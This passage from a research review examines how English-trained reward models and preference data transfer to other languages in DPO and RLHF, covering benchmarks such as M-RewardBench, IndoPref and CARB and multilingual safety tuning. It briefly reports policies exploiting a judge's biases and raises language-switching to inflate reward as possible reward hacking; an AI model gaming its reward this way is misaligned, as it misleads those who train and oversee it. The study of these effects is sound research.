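A value near 1 means that the five vectors point in almost the same direction, so the model has lost most of what distinguished the languages. English-trained reward models stayed closest to the base model on this measure, and Korean-trained ones usually drifted furthest. The drift was larger in Llama, where training on translated data also reduced accuracy more. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Although Korean-trained models usually drifted furthest, the Korean-trained Llama model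 is slightly more accurate on the English test than the Italian-trained one. Machine translation may also have damaged the code and mathematics in the training pairs, which would lower Reasoning accuracy in particular.

The tuned policies showed the same advantage. Hong and colleagues translated 10,000 prompts and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each. A reward model picked the best and worst answers, and the team used those pairs to tune the policy with DPO. GPT-4o then compared the tuned policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Labels from the English-trained reward model raised the win rate by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. They did at least as well as labels from the reward model trained in the target language, with a tie in Chinese.

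The "Multilingual RewardBench" in this study is Hong and colleagues' own translation of the English test, not M-RewardBench, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. GPT-4o averages 76.6% over their four languages and 81.1% over the 23 in M-RewardBench, perhaps because their translations are rougher.

A more serious limit is that the competing reward models were trained on translations. The experiment shows that the English preference pairs outperform their Korean translations, but it can't show that they outperform preferences collected from Korean speakers, because it collected none. Wu and colleagues come closer to that test, since they trained their same-language reward models on human ratings in those languages, but their broadest results concern summaries.

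### One English-trained judge for many languages

Later projects took transfer as a starting point. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used an English DPO model as an implicit reward model. The model scored answers in other languages against the English version of the instruction, and these scores determined the preference pairs for multilingual DPO. Two rounds of this training raised Llama 3's win rate by 12.72% on average, but by only 5.97% after a correction for answer length, so longer answers may account for about half of the gain.

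*CroCo*, published in May 2026, tested a single English-trained judge more broadly. The study used English prompts and their translations into six European languages. The policy wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on English preferences on top of a multilingual base, scored them all. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer was one that scored about two standard deviations below the mean, following earlier work in English that found this more useful than taking the lowest-scoring one. If the scores follow a bell curve, such an answer is usually among the lowest two or three of the 64. The study then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

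This judge averages 88.2% on M-RewardBench and scores between 90% and 92% in the six languages for which *CroCo* gives separate figures. It is also a classifier, so classifiers trained on English preferences evidently don't always show the large losses seen in 2024.

*CroCo* tuned EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. On knowledge and comprehension tests in seven languages, the version tuned with multilingual data changed EuroLLM's averages by between −1.3 points (Italian) and +1.2 (German), and only Italian fell. Aya's averages moved by half a point or so in either direction. The benefit was clearer on open-ended prompts, where the tuned models beat their untuned versions in 28 of 30 comparisons across 15 languages. Two language models judged these comparisons. The verdicts from one of them, Magistral, deserve less weight because it scores only 78.9% on M-RewardBench, against 90.8%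 for the other.

The 15 languages include Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which have little data. EuroLLM was trained separately in each of these four and improved in all of them, most in Galician and Welsh. M-RewardBench covers none of the four, so nobody has published the reward model's accuracy in them. The evaluation also used no human raters, and the Tiny Aya team had already found that a model can get a higher win rate in Welsh merely by producing Welsh.

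In *CroCo*'s tests, English preference pairs were close to a full substitute for same-language pairs in training the policy itself. *CroCo* compares EuroLLM tuned only on English prompts and answers with versions tuned separately on each of the six other languages. Same-language DPO scored higher in four of the six, but only the Italian lead (4.3 points) exceeded half a point, and the Italian average rests on three datasets. English-only training scored higher in Danish by 0.8 points and in Spanish by 1.5.

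Transfer may depend on the tuning method. In Danish, ordinary DPO gained about 0.6 points, while an online version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level. *CroCo* suggests that the online policy learned to exploit the judge's biases. Dang and colleagues had found that online training did better, so a result from one language and one online method isn't conclusive.

### Ranking within a language and scoring across languages

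DPO can tolerate a judge whose scores mean different things in different languages. Suppose a reward model should give an answer the score $r$, but in language $\ell$ it gives

$$\tilde r = a_\ell\, r + b_\ell, \qquad a_\ell > 0$$

A high $b_\ell$ for Hindi raises the score of every Hindi answer by the same amount. The highest-scoring of 64 Hindi answers stays the same, and so does the one two standard deviations below the mean, so *CroCo* would build the same pair. The DPO loss uses only the pair, not the scores, so the inflation doesn't affect the policy. DPO needs answers to be ranked correctly within a language, which is also what M-RewardBench measures.

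Scores do shift between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave M-RewardBench items and their English originals to four reward models and four prompted judges. The same content scored higher in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models. The items are machine translations, contrary to the paper's description, but translation errors would more likely lower scores than raise them. Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to score text higher when they are less certain about it, though uncertainty didn't account for the whole effect.

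Accuracy does not show whether a reward model's scores are comparable across languages. One Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly. When Zhou and colleagues applied one cut-off score to both languages, 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones passed. A developer who keeps every training answer that scores above a fixed cut-off would therefore keep many bad Ukrainian answers.

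RLHF falls in between. In RLOO with two answers per prompt, the shift $b_\ell$ cancels out of the score difference as long as both answers are in the same language. The scale $a_\ell$ does not cancel, and it changes the weight of the reward relative to the drift penalty. If the policy can switch languages, the shift also matters, because an answer in a language that the reward model scores higher gets a higher reward. Zhou and colleagues raise this as a possible form of reward hacking but did not train a policy to test it.

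The multilingual version of *CroCo* runs the same risk because it can pair a chosen answer in one language with a rejected answer in another. For EuroLLM's answers, the average score differed between languages by at most 0.9 points, while the spread within each language was about 6 points, so the risk was small for those seven European languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* found that the same reward model scored cultural material inconsistently across languages, and that the inconsistency was smallest when the prompts were in Chinese. A developer adding Hindi or Hebrew would be safer keeping both answers in each pair in the same language.

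### What the policy learns from English

A good judge doesn't help much if the policy can barely write the language. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on 3,000 English preference pairs and their translations. Ordinary DPO saw both versions but never compared an English answer with a translated one. Their alternative, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), puts all four answers to a prompt in a fixed order: chosen in the target language, chosen in English, rejected in the target language, rejected in English. The ranking part of its loss is

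$$\sum_{i \,\text{above}\, j} \Delta_{ij}\,\big[-\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)\big]$$

where $s_i$ is the implicit reward of answer $i$. This is the DPO loss added up over all six pairs, with weights $\Delta_{ij}$ that depend on the ranking. A further term trains the policy to reproduce the best answer. The table gives win rates (%) against the same model after instruction training only, with GPT-5 as judge.

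| Policy and method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, CRPO | 62.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 56.1 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B, CRPO | 63.1 | 68.2 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 48.6 |

Ordinary DPO improved performance in the three better-resourced languages but harmed it in Swahili and Bengali. CRPO reversed most of that harm by tying the translated answers to English ones, which suggests that English preferences are useful even in those two languages if training connects them to the target language. The older Llama 2 7B stayed below 50% in Swahili and Bengali with either method. The argument for transfer depends on a capable multilingual base model, which Llama 2 probably isn't in these two languages.

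In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models without a learned judge. They used puzzles and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward for a correct answer is equally reliable in Swahili and English, so any shortfall in transfer must come from the policy.

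Transfer was substantial, but English was often not the best source. On new examples of the trained tasks, English training raised French accuracy by 21.8 points, Spanish training by 24.6 and French training by 25.6. English training raised Swahili accuracy by 17.3 points, a little over half of the 32.2-point gain from Swahili training and less than the 20.5-point gain from Telugu training. On tasks absent from training, the advantage of same-language training mostly disappeared.

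Qwen3 models that were already post-trained also often did much worse on hard mathematics when their new training contained no English prompts. Across runs in the 11 training languages, Qwen3-8B's score fell by an average of 14.1 points in the language it had trained on and 18.1 in the others. English-only training avoided most of that loss. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not study open-ended answers, where preference tuning has most of its effect.

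## Whether translated tests capture local preferences and safety

M-RewardBench translates English examples and keeps their original preference labels. A judge with 90% accuracy in Hindi therefore agrees with the English labels 90% of the time, but Hindi speakers may prefer different answers. That hardly matters when one answer contains working code and the other a bug, but it could matter a great deal for advice, manners or refusals.

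### Where native speakers disagreed

Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of three languages to read a sample of translated items and pick the better of each item's two answers, which were shown in random order. The table shows how often the speakers agreed with the labels before and after the team refined the benchmark.

| Language | Before refinement (%) | After refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|
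| Hindi | 84.1 | 94.2 |
| Indonesian | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| Spanish | 80.0 | 98.0 |

Part of the refinement was cleaning, such as removing bad translations. But most disagreements came from the Safety category, where speakers had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these choices as annotation errors, conferred with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the category is meant to test. The later figures therefore aren't an independent measure of what speakers of these languages want.

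One of the paper's Indonesian examples shows how hard it is to call such a choice an error. An anxious user has read that plants such as valerian root or kava can help. The chosen answer declines to explain how to prepare a home remedy from them, and the rejected one gives general guidelines. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the native speaker disagreed with the label or with a reward model.) There is some reason to refuse, since kava can damage the liver. But herbal drinks are an everyday remedy in Indonesia, and an Indonesian could reasonably find the refusal useless.

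Plenty of English speakers could too. The study did not show the same pairs to an English control group, so it can't separate a cultural difference from a general dislike of refusals. Spanish began with the lowest agreement of the three languages, which would be surprising if distance from English-speaking culture were the main cause. Other disagreements are plainly mistakes. For example, another Indonesian item asks for the best way to destroy an opponent at chess, and a preference for the refusal is hard to attribute to culture.

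Gehrmann (2025) offers another explanation in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. He argues that whether a refusal is correct depends on the application and its policies, so a general-purpose benchmark can't provide one correct label for everyone. A pharmacy's chatbot and a children's tutor might need opposite labels for the kava question, in Indonesian or in English. On this view, the annotators weren't wrong, but they weren't necessarily expressing Indonesian values either, because nobody had told them which policy to apply.

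Gureja and colleagues also allow that culture may explain some differences. In their limitations section, they mention cases where the preferred answer flips between English and another language, and they leave cultural preferences to future work.

### Tests built from other material

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) argues against translating whole preference datasets because translation can introduce errors that invalidate the original labels and misses problems that arise only outside English. The benchmark covers 18 languages and takes much of its material from sources other than translated datasets. Its Chat pairs come from conversations that people wrote and ranked in seven languages. Its Linguistics items involve rhymes and homophones within each language, the kind of item that M-RewardBench had to discard.

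The 12 judges in the study averaged 68.9%, and none reached 75% on Chat, the part closest to a test of local preference. But rankings of everyday conversation are noisy in any language, so the low scores may not be due to culture.

Some of the failures were failures of comprehension. Son and colleagues gave judges a reading exercise and a scrambled version of it in 122 languages. If $\Delta S_\ell$ is the average score of the intact exercises minus that of the scrambled ones in language $\ell$, their consistency index over $N$ languages is

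$$\mathrm{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell} \frac{\Delta S_\ell}{\max_k \Delta S_k}$$

An index of 1 means that the judge separates good from bad equally well in every language. Proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open ones rarely exceeded 0.6. In languages with little text, good exercises scored lower and bad ones higher, which narrowed the gap between them. One open judge praised an English exercise as clear and relevant but described the same exercise in Malayalam as disconnected from the passage, which a difference in values could not explain.

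Son and colleagues also used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each of a set of competition mathematics problems in many languages. MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 1%. The comparison is fragile because it includes only five models, and mathematics has little to do with local preferences.

CARB, the cultural benchmark from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tests local preferences and safety more directly than translated tests do. (The paper prints the name as CARE in places.) It covers ten cultures, each with its own language, and four areas: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idiomatic language. The judge must pick the best of four answers, so guessing gets 25%. A strong language model wrote the best answer using reference material about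 the right culture, and models wrote the other three using material about a wrong one. Human annotators checked 200 items per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time.

The paper also trained judges on a mixture of general and cultural preference data. The M-RewardBench scores below cover only Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

| Judge | M-RewardBench (%) | CARB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.3 | 76.0 |
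| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 90.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the paper's method | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1 7B, original training | 77.8 | 54.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, retrained on the paper's data | 79.2 | 75.5 |

Retraining RM-R1 raised its CARB score by 21 points but its M-RewardBench score by only 1.4. A developer watching only M-RewardBench would hardly have noticed the change. Some of the CARB gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark's style of question, since the training mixture included data the same team had prepared.

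CARB scores predicted the quality of tuned policies better than M-RewardBench scores did, which is unsurprising because the tests of those policies were also about regional knowledge and culture. This result doesn't show that M-RewardBench fails to predict general helpfulness in Arabic or Thai.

CARB has some of the problems it was meant to solve. Language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o translated some of the prompts from English. Values were the hardest area for judges. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, which records how opinion divides within each country, so a single correct answer can at best represent a majority. Weaker judges' scores also changed more with surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture or the language of the answer, than with the cultural fact itself. A policy tuned with such a judge could therefore learn to mention a culture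 more often without becoming more accurate about it.

### A fifteen-point gap in Indonesian

For *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), native speakers prepared 522 prompts in Indonesian, none of them translated. They wrote some from scratch and adapted others from teaching materials, articles and websites. Five language models answered each prompt. Two groups of native speakers rated the answers for relevance and fluency and chose a favourite, which gave 4,099 preference pairs.

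*mR3* reports that its 14-billion-parameter judge scores 74.1% on IndoPref and 89.2% on M-RewardBench. The M-RewardBench score is an average over 23 languages, but most judges in the original M-RewardBench results scored close to their average on Indonesian. The 15-point gap is not necessarily the share of Indonesian preferences that a translated test misses.

The results by category don't fit that reading well. If culture were the main obstacle, judges should do worst on open questions and creative writing, and best on code. Across the 12 judges that Wiyono and colleagues tested, the reverse happened:

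| Category | Lowest judge (%) | Highest judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 75.7 | 84.7 |
| Creative writing | 75.4 | 83.1 |
| Safety | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| Coding | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| Translation | 40.6 | 60.9 |

The top score in creative writing belongs to the 4-billion-parameter R3 judge, whose training as a judge was entirely in English.

Harder pairs are a more likely explanation for the lower scores on IndoPref. Half of M-RewardBench is mathematics and code, where one answer is verifiably wrong. IndoPref compares answers from five competent chat models, including GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 8B, and many of those pairs must be close in quality. Strong judges of very different sizes and training all score between about 68% and 74%, which would be expected if some pairs were nearly tied. The mR3 judge also scores 86.1% on MM-Eval, which isn't translated wholesale, so avoiding wholesale translation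 doesn't by itself lower scores to IndoPref's level.

Label noise is harder to assess. The two groups' ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency (1 is perfect agreement). But those figures measure agreement on ratings of single answers, not how firmly people preferred one good answer to another. The annotators were also few and came from a narrow demographic range. Testing the same judges on English speakers' rankings of the same five models would show how much of the gap is specific to Indonesian.

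Translating the judging instructions into Indonesian lowered GPT-4.1's score from 69.8% to 63.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by less than half a point.

Translation is the weakest category in IndoPref and the only part of M-RewardBench whose labels come from human ratings of the translated text itself. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation-quality metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs. It scored 68% into German and 86% into Chinese, compared with 61% and 80% for GPT-4o. Into English, it scored 59% from both languages, which was worse than GPT-4o. Gehrmann uses the result to argue that people who build reward models neglect existing evaluation metrics. The comparison makes CometKiwi look slightly better than it is, because each direction has only 100 pairs and Gureja and colleagues' full results include several judges that scored 84% to 86% into Chinese. CometKiwi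 still does strikingly well for such a small model. For a narrow skill with good human ratings, a specialised judge may be a better choice than a general one.

### What happens to safety judgements

Refusals caused most of the human disagreements, so M-RewardBench's safety scores need particular care. These are the changes in Safety accuracy from English to the average of the other languages:

| Judge | Type | Change (points) |
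|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | generative | +2.90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative | −3.22 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | generative | −3.22 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | classifier | −3.39 |
| GPT-4o | generative | −4.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | generative | −4.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | generative | −8.51 |
| Command R+ | generative | −9.60 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | implicit | −11.46 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | classifier | −11.74 |

The ten figures average −5.7, although the paper reports −5.96. Llama 3 70B improved while its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, lost 8.5 points, so neither size nor model family determines the loss.

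The safety category averages a judge's results on dangerous requests with its results on harmless ones that deserve an answer, so a drop in the score doesn't necessarily mean that the judge approves of more harmful answers. Tuning a Persian chatbot with a judge that fails on the dangerous requests would make the chatbot unsafe, while using one that fails on the harmless requests would make it needlessly cautious.

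The instructions to generative judges also make the results harder to interpret. They list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, but leave out harm. A judge that follows them literally may prefer the helpful but harmful answer, much as the human annotators did.

Safety results vary widely across other tests. In MM-Eval's Safety part, eight of the 12 judges scored below 50%, so they usually preferred the harmful answer. Accuracy was also 18.4% lower in low-resource languages than in English. The harmful answers there were machine translations, while a model wrote the refusals directly, so fluency should have helped the judges choose the refusals. Son and colleagues suspect that the adversarial style of the prompts caused the poor results. In CARB, by contrast, judges did best on safety. Almost all such tests treat safety as a choice between refusing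 and complying, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out, so they miss conversations in which a model quietly accepts a user's dangerous premise.

### Global and local harms

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) examined the behaviour of tuned policies. The Cohere team paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and label each one as global or local. A global harm, such as a request for help with self-harm, is recognisable anywhere, while a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to recognise. In one Filipino prompt, for example, the user asks why the Badjao should not be educated. To recognise the harm, a reader has to know that the Badjao are an Indigenous group long excluded from schooling.

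The team used 100 of these prompts per language as seeds. Command R+ rephrased them into a larger set, two models answered, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The team then trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six languages, using instruction training and DPO, with safety pairs making up 15% of the data. For the human-written prompts, the table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 classed as harmful. The first row is calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

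| Safety pairs used in training | Local harms (%) | Global harms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none (the base model) | about 26 | about 36 |
| global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global harms alone removed most of the local ones, which supports the case for transfer. But training on local harms worked best for both kinds. Locally written prompts may teach a broader idea of harm, although, oddly, adding global examples to them made the result worse. Aakanksha and colleagues call for more research on this. With both kinds in training, harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi but by only 32% in French, where local harms increased.

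GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and supplied these scores. When native speakers checked a sample, they classed 30.5% of the tuned model's answers as harmful, compared with GPT-4's 14.4%. For the base model, the figures were 56.7% and 30.8%. Tuning reduced harmful answers by both measures, but GPT-4 flagged only about half as many as the native speakers did. The paper describes the agreement as high, which overstates it. The six languages included English, so some of the gap may come from English answers.

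In this study native speakers were stricter than the model, while in M-RewardBench they were more lenient than the labels. The two teams asked different questions, and a person can prefer a detailed answer to a refusal but still call that answer harmful when asked. Anyone collecting local preferences on safety has to decide whether to train the model on which answers people prefer or on which they consider harmful.

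### Weak rewards or thin pre-training

A judge that misinterprets Swahili could make a policy unsafe in Swahili. Both models might also be weak in Swahili because neither had much of it in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from ordinary text. Low reward accuracy would then accompany unsafe behaviour without causing it, and improving the judge would do little to make the policy safer.

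*The Language Barrier* (2024) supports the second explanation. It found that instruction training and RLHF reduced harmful answers in high-resource languages, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. The paper traces the problem to the limited text in those languages during pre-training. Its models are old, but the finding gives reason to doubt that training on safety pairs in Hausa would make a model safe in Hausa.

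*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion. Several of the studies identify pre-training coverage as the main bottleneck. The review also lists scarce native preference data, poor transfer of safety behaviour and a lack of culturally aware tests. It can't show how much each contributes, because a language with little text usually has few preference pairs and few benchmarks as well.

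The Aya experiment shows that preference data has an effect of its own. With the same base model, switching from global to local safety pairs cut harmful answers to global prompts from 12.2% to 8.0%. But Aya 23 had been built for all six of those languages. Together with *The Language Barrier*, this suggests that good preference data helps much more once a model handles a language reasonably well.

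*MPO* (2025) uses a model's internal reward gap, which is how much more strongly the model favours a safe answer than an unsafe one. It trains the gap in other languages toward the gap in the language where the model is best aligned, usually English. This makes training less dependent on the uneven quality of preference data across languages. The resulting gaps were larger than DPO's in every language tested, but this is weak evidence of safer behaviour because the method optimises the gap directly. Lemofouet and colleagues report that MPO also beat RLHF and DPO on multilingual safety benchmarks.

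If that holds up, part of the safety problem is that the model fails to apply in one language what it has learned in another, and English data can help fix this. But the method also transfers the idea of harm that the model learned from English. It would probably work well for requests that are dangerous everywhere. For the question about the Badjao, it can transfer only what the model already understands in English.
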